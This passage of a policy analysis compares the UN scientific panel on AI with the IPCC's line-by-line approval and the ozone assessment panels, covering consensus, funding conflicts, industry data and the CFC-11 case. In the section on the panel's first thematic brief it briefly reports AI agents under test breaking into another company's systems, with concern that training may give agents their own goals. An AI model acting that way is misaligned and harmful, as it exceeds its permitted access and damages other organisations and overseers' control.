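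This is weak evidence that the members agreed, though it may mean that they negotiated well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its report's content as a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. A member who rejected one finding could therefore sign the report in good conscience, and readers would not learn which finding it was.

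Bengio described no stage of the drafting at which governments comment on the text. He said at the launch that people who had watched governments argue over the climate panel's summaries had advised the members to separate the science from the politics. Ressa argued that leaving out recommendations made the report “usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila”.

The panel published the report on 1 July 2026. The panel found that AI was already useful in science, health and agriculture, but that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. It reported that 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models for themselves.

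Some of this resembles the International AI Safety Report because the two are connected. Bengio is one of the UN panel's 40 members and has the final say on the other report, and Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on that report's synthesis. A government that doubts Bengio's judgement should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

### Is consensus a floor?

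Ressa told the Assembly and the press that governments were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She argued that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move toward the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence. If so, a distrustful reader should give the panel's warnings extra weight, because such caution makes false alarms less likely.

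But the members did not need to be unanimous. Bengio explained that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to points on which a sufficient majority agreed. Ressa therefore went further than the disclaimer when she called the report “the minimum we all agree on” at the launch. Compromise also removes strong reassurances along with strong warnings, so the report may be a middle estimate of the risk rather than a lower limit, and the true risk could be higher or lower.

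A sceptic could also read "floor" as encouraging more worry than the published evidence justifies. The panel could answer this by publishing the findings it considered and dropped, with its reasons. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether the members removed mostly warnings or mostly good news.

### What governments asked for

The co-chairs first briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before publication. The United States did not speak. Those who did welcomed the panel but wanted different things from it.

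| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China (the developing countries' bloc) | Fair access to AI, technology transfer, “concrete and actionable recommendations” |
| European Union | Safeguards against conflicts of interest, an account of how the report would reflect disagreements, quick briefs between reports |
| India | Strict adherence to the mandate, no policy prescriptions, equal attention to benefits |
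| Iran | An equal part for developing countries in making the rules, respect for national sovereignty |
| Russia | No military subjects, political neutrality, attention to the concentration of AI in a few states |
| China | Practical recommendations, sharing of open-source technology, no “AI Iron curtain” |
| United Kingdom | Details of the method and of any drafting by non-members, no duplication of the International AI Safety Report |
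| Pakistan | Independence from governments and large technology companies, attention to development |

The Group of 77's statement asked about recommendations, and Kenya, the Philippines and Bangladesh also spoke of recommendations they hoped to see. India aligned itself with the Group's statement but then warned the panel against making any. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations, because making them would politicise it very quickly. This protects the panel's legitimacy with countries like India but makes it less salient to those that came for practical advice.

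Almost everyone praised independence or neutrality, but they meant different things by it. France meant freedom from power and money, and urged the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Russia wanted a politically neutral text that stayed away from military matters. South Korea wanted the governance of AI to be “evidence-driven rather than fear-driven”. The panel could satisfy all of them in June, before any of them had seen the report, but any strong finding is likely to disappoint someone.

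Morocco's delegate gave the best reason for a government to use the panel, which was that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. Russia asked the co-chairs how people could keep oversight of AI as systems increasingly help to build their successors. Bengio answered that scientists do not yet know how to ensure that AI systems behave as instructed. Russia could have confined itself to a prepared complaint, so asking a technical question in public was a small sign of engagement.

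### Undisclosed interests and other complaints

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture by donors or industry. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from people who had opposed it from the start.

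They accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement, although the panel says its mandate is to document both “consensus and disagreements”. The criticism is mostly fair. The report does admit uncertainty, and Ressa pointed out at the launch that it flags the economy and labour markets as areas where science cannot yet support confident conclusions. But saying that the evidence is thin doesn't tell readers where experts disagree and why.

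The researchers also object to the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it bases its claims about AI's capabilities largely on material from developers and people close to them. One example is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Ressa said at the launch that only developers can watch their systems in real use, and that everyone else gets “what they choose to share”. This explains why the panel relied on such evidence, but not how its members corrected for its source.

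The critics also ask why catastrophic risk and the most advanced models receive more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio had told the Assembly that the whole panel chose the working groups' themes for their relevance to policy. He did not explain how members ranked the groups' findings, and the panel has published no method for doing so.

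Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the search for neutral wording also led the panel to leave objectives, and the people who set them, out of its definition of AI. The panel's definition refers to machine systems that “perceive, learn and act”, whereas the OECD's 2019 definition referred to systems that work towards “human-defined objectives”. Salvaggio thinks this omission makes it harder for governments to hold developers responsible. He acknowledges that the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but a country with few AI specialists might well copy the definition into law without reading that part.

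The panel is most open to criticism over its funding. Its named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. The panel does not disclose the amounts, any conditions or the split between money and help in kind. Its report also contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Ressa had told the Assembly in June that members update their disclosures, limit who can attend meetings or see documents, and raise any concern about undue influence with one another. These safeguards may work well, but outsiders cannot verify that.

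*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in *Byline Times* in September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged “conflicts” of interest. A conflict of interest does not show that a donor influenced a finding, but it damages the panel's credibility more when readers learn of it from a newspaper, because they will wonder what else the private disclosures contain.

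Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies:

- a published method for judging evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements
- public records of how the panel develops its reports
- competing views set out side by side, in calibrated language
- full declarations of members' interests and donors' terms, with a standing committee that can require members to step aside
- pooled funding, and a clear separation between the scientific work and the secretariat

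The panel could adopt the first three without anyone's permission. A published method would have few drawbacks, and Britain had asked for one twice by the end of June. Public records of the discussions are riskier, because a scientist who wants to criticise a company or government at home may speak more freely in private. Other bodies differ on whether to publish declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable database, whereas the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. An independent committee could therefore help even if the AI panel kept its declarations private.

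### The first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief. The brief covered an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company. The panel released an unedited advance version while world leaders were gathering in New York. Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel also took a bolder tone than a search for the centre would suggest, saying in its press release that “the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling”.

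The brief separates evidence about the incident from possible future developments. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would remain controllable. It said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and the graver concern was that current training methods may lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

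Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, would reverse that order. They accuse the panel of presenting corporate misconduct as a technical mystery, and they question why it chose this case. In June, Ressa had listed possible topics that included the environment, child safety and whether existing rules work. A panel meant to give early warnings has to be able to change its plans, but without published criteria it cannot easily show that it would have treated another company, or one from another country, the same way.

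The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. India and Russia had both told the panel in June to keep to its mandate, and governments that want it confined to civilian matters may see this as a step towards the limit of that mandate.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the brief on the day it appeared. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) closely follows the panel's press release, reports the findings without expressing doubt and identifies both companies as American. Official media in a rival state were thus willing to pass on the panel's conclusions, but a failure at an American company did China no harm. A brief about a Chinese developer would be a much harder test of that willingness.

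The panel's next annual report is for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session, so governments could close the panel even though they cannot change the text of its report.

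## The climate panel, where governments approve every line

The climate panel, the IPCC, lets governments change its text, which neither of the two AI assessments does. Delegates from its member governments must agree to every sentence of the summary for policymakers, the short text at the front of each report. Supporters of this line-by-line approval say it commits governments with opposed interests to the same facts, while critics say it lets those governments remove facts they dislike. Both are largely right, though about different kinds of finding.

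### From outline to approved summary

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, three years after the Villach meeting. Its 195 member governments commission a new set of reports every five to eight years. One working group covers the physical science of climate change, a second its impacts, and a third ways to limit it, known as mitigation. A synthesis report then combines their findings. The sixth cycle, the latest completed, involved 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

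Governments have a role at almost every stage, as Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell explain in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (2025). They decide whether to produce a report, elect the experts who lead the work, nominate authors and approve an outline. Delegates argue even over the outline, which contains only chapter titles and indicative bullet points. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observation of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, reports that some delegates have opposed terms such as “fossil fuel” at this stage.

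The authors then write on their own. Experts review the drafts, and governments comment on the second draft and the draft summary. The authors learn from the governments' comments which statements governments will resist. According to De Pryck, this can lead authors to censor themselves, but they may also keep a statement and prepare to defend it.

The approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence, with the authors on a podium to answer them. A delegate who wants a change usually argues that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced or too prescriptive, and the authors suggest new wording. If only a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. A dispute among many delegations goes to a contact group, which can meet for days. Two delegates lead the group, one from a developed country and one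 from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

When no wording satisfies everyone, delegates can delete the sentence by agreement or record the disagreement in a footnote. Governments seldom want to be named in a summary, so they generally ask for their reservations to go in the meeting's minutes instead.

The authors' main protection is that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. Delegates also cannot easily change a statement against the authors' wishes, because doing so would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. John Broome, a philosopher and IPCC author, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became “suddenly more cooperative”, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

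Governments endorse the chapters more loosely. They “accept” them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Older rules, reprinted by the National Academies, required the cover to state that the working group had accepted the report but “not approved [it] in detail”. Each report therefore has a short part that governments have negotiated and a much longer part that scientists control.

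### What a government gives up

A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss its findings later as the opinion of foreign scientists, because its delegates could have objected to any sentence. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and “therefore have full ownership of its contents”. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) reports that negotiators in UN climate talks, which also work by consensus, do not usually question an approved summary. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate change.

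But approval does not commit governments to act, and some have distanced themselves from reports they approved. In October 2018 the first Trump administration joined the consensus on a summary about 1.5 °C of warming, then asked for the minutes to state that approval “should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings”. At the climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text “welcoming” the report, because others could use it to call for stricter action. De Pryck concludes that a government can approve a finding without accepting it.

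The conference dispute is modest evidence for the supporters' claim, because the four governments would have had less reason to fight over the report's status if an approved text carried no weight. The American statement is harder to reconcile with that claim, since the United States had just had the chance to object and had used it. Approval by a delegation also does little to inform politicians at home. Britain takes part in the line-by-line approval of the summaries, yet British parliamentarians underestimate how soon global emissions need to peak.

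### “Discernible” in Madrid

In November 1995 delegates met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary of the IPCC's second assessment. The most contentious question was whether people were already changing the climate. Five years earlier, the IPCC had expected unequivocal detection of a human effect to take a decade or more. Now the authors wanted to call the human influence “appreciable”.

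Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, whose revenues depended on oil, objected. The climate scientist Michael Mann recalls two days of debate over that one word before the meeting settled on “discernible” (*Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*). The approved sentence was “the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate”.

"Discernible" was weaker than "appreciable" because it meant only that the influence was large enough to detect, not that it was large enough to matter. But the main claim survived, and two governments with a strong financial interest in rejecting it had allowed it. A reader who suspected the scientists of alarmism therefore had more reason to believe the weaker sentence than a stronger one from the scientists alone.

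Benjamin Santer, who led the writing of the chapter that supported the sentence, revised the chapter after the meeting. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of removing expressions of doubt from a chapter that scientists and governments had already accepted. Santer and other scientists replied that the changes responded to review comments, including some from governments, and that the IPCC's procedures required the changes.

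Even if every edit improved the chapter, the timing made the chapter easy to attack. Readers expect a summary to follow from the chapters, and changing a chapter after a political negotiation seems to reverse that order. The IPCC still allows such changes, but apart from minor editing, its current rules limit them to those needed to make the chapters consistent with the summary. The rules also call for a written list of the changes, so critics can see what changed and argue about particular edits.

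### What Berlin removed

Delegates met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment, while their governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The draft contained graphs of greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by region or income. Several governments did not want these graphs in an approved text during the negotiations, because showing where emissions were growing bore directly on who should make cuts. A paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had worked caused a similar conflict.

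The summary lost three whole figures and ten figure panels that categorised countries in this way (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*). The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Some of the report's authors complained publicly that the text had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

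The evidence stayed in the full report. Its technical summary still shows emissions by income group, and its chapter on international cooperation assesses the Kyoto Protocol. A ministry with its own climate specialists could find both. But a negotiator could not cite the graphs as approved by every government, and officials who read only the approved summary would not know the graphs existed. The cuts therefore probably harmed governments with few experts the most.

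Political sensitivity alone does not explain the cuts. In September 2013 delegates had approved the physical science summary of the same assessment, which introduced a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming reaches a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study that draws on interviews, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. The chapter's authors had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, and had prepared the chapter accordingly. The carbon budget was reportedly the last item to pass.

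A carbon budget has large consequences for countries that burn or sell fossil fuels. Unlike the Berlin graphs, however, it does not sort countries into groups or suggest how much each should cut, which may have made it easier for opponents to accept.

### Counting the changes

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

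| Passage in the fifth assessment | Words in draft | Words in final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions (the carbon budget) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective, impacts summary | 445 | 593 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective, synthesis summary | 156 | 0 |
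| International cooperation | 677 | 233 |

When delegates argued over physical findings, the text usually got longer because they asked for explanations and qualifications. The largest cuts were to text about relations between states. The two boxes fit this pattern less well. Both covered the treaty's aim of preventing dangerous climate change, but one grew and delegates deleted the other. Mach and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the mood of a session and how its scientific chairs manage it.

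Change in length is a crude measure of government influence. The Berlin summary grew by 27% even though it lost its most disputed figures. A better indicator is the number of words deleted for every 100 added, which was 33 in Berlin and between 9 and 13 in the other three summaries of that assessment.

The researchers then examined one summary, on climate impacts, in more detail, assigning up to two purposes to each of its 886 revisions. The authors had made 598 of them before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments. These mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 revisions made during the session more often added policy-relevant material or examples, or adjusted the emphasis and balance of a judgement.

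These figures are evidence against the idea that delegates spend the week weakening the science, but they don't settle the matter. Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they coded, and in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* he called the approval process “a little jewel”. He and his colleagues knew the reasons for many edits from experience, which helped them code the text but also gave them a stake in the result. None of their 11 categories was for protecting a country's interests. A delegate who wants a softer finding will ask for clarity or balance, and the edit will go into one of those categories.

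De Pryck, who had no such role in the summaries, reaches a fairly similar view. Most government comments make a summary clearer, and some give abstract statements a “much needed ‘reality check’”. Other comments are political, and a small group of countries dominates the discussion. In 2023, for example, Finland tried to get fossil fuels named in the synthesis summary as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

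The complaint that government approval waters down the summary is strongest where a finding points to particular countries or industries. Governments with reasons to object have agreed to everything in an approved summary, which is good evidence for the findings it includes. An omission is almost no evidence either way, because the finding may have been poorly supported or merely unwelcome, and readers have to check the underlying chapters to find out which.

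### A fight over dates

Governments have spent much of the seventh assessment arguing about when to publish it. They disagree mainly about whether all three working group reports should be ready for the second "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress, which ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed to agree for the sixth time in a row at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Governments had settled the timetables of the two previous assessments with little difficulty, according to IISD's *IPCC-63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*.

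Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, as Basu reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). The Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four schedules. The fastest would finish in September 2028, while the slowest, which drew on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, would put the impacts report in April 2029 and the mitigation report in July 2029.

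The countries that want more time say they are defending fairness. India told the meeting that its concern was the "meaningful participation of developing countries' scientific communities" (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Saudi Arabia objected to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". India had reason to worry about representation long before this dispute, and reviewing three large reports within a few months is hard for a small ministry. But the least developed countries, which have the smallest ministries, want the earlier dates.

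Delay would also suit a government that expects the findings to embarrass it at the stocktake. Motives are hard to prove, but both camps act as if it matters whether approved findings exist when negotiators meet. That fits the claim that approval makes findings hard to dismiss. It also exposes a weakness in the procedure. The IPCC sets its timetable by consensus too, so a government that could not keep a finding out of a summary may still be able to postpone the summary until after the decisions it was meant to inform.

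The quarrel nearly stopped the work. The Addis Ababa meeting also ended without a budget, so governments had to agree on one online before the end of the year. On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

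### The United States withdraws

The United States had already stopped taking part. According to *Between urgency and inclusion* (Mohite, 2025), it pulled out of an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, days before the start. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity and the UN climate treaty under which the Paris talks took place.

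The memorandum states that membership of these bodies is contrary to American interests, but it does not dispute any scientific finding. An accompanying White House fact sheet said that many of the bodies promote “radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs”, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

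By then American governments of both parties had been approving IPCC summaries for more than three decades, but this did not keep the United States in the IPCC. Approval works mainly by making it awkward for a government to contradict itself in front of other governments. An administration that leaves both the scientific panel and the negotiations has little reason to care about that awkwardness. By contrast, the first Trump administration stayed in the IPCC and thought it worth explaining in the minutes what its approval did not mean.

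The same administration declined to back the International AI Safety Report, so its withdrawals do not seem to depend on whether governments approve the text. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, has contested the IPCC's wording since Madrid and remains a member. A government that dislikes the findings but wants to influence the talks has good reason to stay.

Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reports that the withdrawal has put the IPCC's budget under significant pressure. Scientists working on the new reports warned of a shortage of money in an open letter, according to Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026). American scientists can still take part. The US Academic Alliance for the IPCC helps to nominate experts for the seventh assessment, according to AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*, and the IPCC's interim secretary, Ko Barrett, is American.

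The summaries that earlier administrations approved remain in force, and other governments, courts and a future president can still cite them. But unless the United States rejoins before the approval sessions for the next summaries, no American delegate will have agreed to them, although American scientists will have helped write the chapters. A later administration that wanted to use the new summaries would have to defend them at home as texts that other governments had negotiated.

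## The ozone panels, which needed data and expertise from industry

The United States kept a leading role in the ozone assessments after the January 2026 order that withdrew it from the climate panel. Two of the four co-chairs of the latest assessment work for US government agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Bo Yao, a Chinese scientist, is one of three lead authors of the assessment's chapter on ozone-depleting gases.

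Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. To predict the damage, scientists needed the producers' sales figures to estimate how much CFC had reached the air. The producers' engineers also knew which chemicals might replace CFCs, and at what cost. But the producers stood to lose a large business if governments banned CFCs.

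### One assessment instead of several

Until the mid-1980s, several governments and the European Commission sponsored their own reports on ozone, with differing results. Even one country's estimates could change widely, as when the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a standard history of the subject, Edward Parson argues that each side in the early negotiations could cite whichever report suited it.

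The 1985 assessment replaced these with a single three-volume report. NASA organised it with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and other agencies, and about 150 scientists took part. In Parson's view, the assessment included so many of the leading researchers that no government could produce a credible rival. The report warned of large ozone losses if CFC production kept growing. Negotiations on controls began in December 1986. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

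Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty that preceded the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, before the big international report came out. WMO, which sponsored the series of assessments, nevertheless credits the series with providing the basis for both treaties.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, later wrote that the negotiators had not based it on the Antarctic ozone hole, because nobody yet knew the hole's cause. The flights that tied the hole firmly to chlorine were still under way when governments signed. A more familiar account credits the hole with bringing about the treaty. Young, in *How humanity successfully averted an environmental catastrophe*, recalls that scientists in the 1970s expected fairly modest effects, and that British researchers then reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Axios' *Ozone layer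 on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) likewise describes the treaty as following the discovery of Antarctic losses linked to CFCs. The hole may still have alarmed ministers and voters, and it probably mattered more in 1990, when governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

Others explain the treaty by the prospect of substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them, which made cuts look affordable. But the main producers set up their joint programme to test replacements only after the treaty, so the treaty seems to have encouraged the development of substitutes at least as much as it depended on them. Nobody can separate the effect of the 1985 assessment from everything else that happened in the two years before the treaty. It is easier to defend the narrower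 claim that the assessment ended the argument over whose science to use.

### Twenty companies and an accountant

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, collected the production figures through a trusted intermediary, a body that receives private data in confidence and passes on totals or findings. The intermediary was an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) shows how the arrangement worked for the two most important CFCs:

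1. The association asked producers around the world to take part.
2. Each producer sent its completed questionnaire straight to the accountants, so that competitors did not see it.
3. The accountants added up the answers and published totals by year, by use and by hemisphere. They named the 20 reporting companies but gave no company's own figures.
4. DuPont used the totals to estimate how much gas had escaped into the air, since a spray can releases its contents within months and a refrigerator may hold them for years.
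5. The association passed the results to a UNEP committee on the ozone layer.

The accountants wrote that they had "made no attempt to independently verify" the answers. The companies estimated the probable error in their own totals at about 1%. Producers that did not report were the larger problem.

| Production in 1981, million pounds | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 632.6 | 774.5 |
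| India (estimate) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe (estimate) | 50.6 | 213.5 |
| China | Assumed to be zero | Assumed to be zero |

More than a fifth of the world total for CFC-12 in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982) was guesswork about the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union had published production figures for 1968 to 1975, which grew by 18% a year, and the association assumed that this growth had continued. It put Eastern Europe at 15% of the Soviet figure. In earlier years, it had assumed Soviet growth of only 3% a year after 1975. Starting from the same 1975 estimate, growth of 3% gives about 94 million pounds of CFC-12 for the bloc in 1981, and 18% gives 214 million. The choice of growth rate for one country that did not report therefore changed the world total by more than a tenth.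 The association knew that China made both gases but left it out because it had no reasonable estimate of the quantity.

DuPont's role in step 4 gave a suspicious reader another reason for doubt, but outsiders could check the work. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had counted 6 million pounds of CFC-12 in American home refrigerators and freezers for 1976, while the association had 72 million pounds in its category for sealed refrigeration. The association published the discrepancy and revised its method. Scientists were also measuring CFCs in the atmosphere, so a large error in the totals would eventually have shown up in those measurements.

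The producers kept supplying figures for years. *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1995*, from a later industry body called AFEAS, extended them to newer chemicals. Industry totals were enough because a molecule of CFC does the same damage whoever made it. Totals across AI companies would not be enough if the danger lies in one company's model.

### Engineers on the technology panel

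The Montreal Protocol requires governments to assess its controls from 1990 and at least every four years after that, as quoted in a draft UNEP report (1989). Three panels advise them, on the science, on environmental effects, and on technology and economics (UNEP, *Synthesis of the Reports*, 1999). Delegates negotiate over how to respond to the science panel's text but do not approve it line by line.

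The technology panel tells governments whether a replacement works, when it will be ready and what it will cost. Companies hold much of that knowledge, so industry engineers sit on the panel and its specialist committees alongside academics and officials. UNEP's *2002 TOC Refrigeration, A/C and Heat Pumps Assessment Report* (2003) includes a disclaimer on behalf of the companies that employ the experts. The panel also includes members from rival states. Its latest progress report, TEAP (2026), lists 21 members, including four Americans and two Chinese.

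Under terms of reference that governments adopted in 2012, panel members disclose their interests every year and may have to stand aside from work in which they have a conflict of interest. The treaty's secretariat publishes these disclosures, whereas the UN's AI panel does not publish its members'. But readers learn from a disclosure only who employs an engineer, not whether the engineer called a deadline unrealistic because it was or because the employer had old stock to sell.

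Parson argues that experts from competing firms checked one another's claims, since a company with a replacement ready had every reason to challenge a competitor who said replacement was impossible. This works less well when the whole industry wants the same thing. Chemical companies favoured hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as replacements. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut them until 2016. The panel's job was to protect ozone, so this does not prove it was biased, but disclosure rules would not prevent such an outcome.

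### The return of CFC-11

Governments had agreed to end CFC-11 production worldwide by 2010. The gas stays in the air for decades, so scientists expected its concentration to fall slowly and steadily. It fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018, according to the *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), written for the treaty's science panel. The gap in concentration between the hemispheres also widened, which pointed to a source in the north. A study published in May 2018 put average emissions in 2014–2016 at 67,000 tonnes a year, about 13,000 tonnes more than in 2002–2012.

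A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China, and ran weather models to work out where polluted air had come from. Some of them describe the method in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

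Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but Chipperfield and colleagues judged that leaks could not explain the rise and that somebody was making the gas again. They attributed 60% of the global increase to eastern China, give or take 40 percentage points. Few parts of the world have stations close enough for this kind of tracing, so some of the remainder may have come from unmonitored places.

In June 2018, on-the-ground investigations by the Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and the *New York Times* pointed to eight factories in China (UNEP, 2018). China told the campaigners that it was following up their findings but could not confirm their calculations, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

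China never publicly accepted the scientists' figure. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019), published in *China Daily*, reported that a centre at the environment ministry had called significant use of CFC-11 "impossible". The centre relied on an industry association's calculation that legal foaming agents accounted for all the foam the country had produced. It also stressed the uncertainty in the foreign estimates, but welcomed the monitoring and said China might start building its own stations in 2021.

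The government cracked down all the same. China's submission to the treaty's members, UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes these measures:

- Officials shut three illegal CFC-11 plants, two in July 2018 and one in May 2019. One stood behind a seafood workshop.
- They inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. They inspected another 656 in 2019.
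- From June 2019, inspectors stayed on site at all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product.
- Ten legal producers of another refrigerant set up a hotline and offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production or use.

The plants that officials found were far too small to explain the measurements. The ministry centre counted 84 tonnes seized in CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018, little more than 1% of the estimated rise in a single year. Officials either missed most of the producers or arrived after many of them had closed.

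In 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, and emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by five to 16 months worldwide, and the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by up to three years.

Publication may not have caused all of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, since some illegal production may have stopped earlier for other reasons. Factories that make CFC-11 tend to release carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 as well. In eastern China, CFC-12 emissions dropped in around 2016 and carbon tetrachloride emissions in around 2017, before the first study came out. The raids and inspections probably sped up the decline and made it harder for producers to start again, but how much of the fall they caused cannot be determined from the measurements.

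### Why a finding against China led to action

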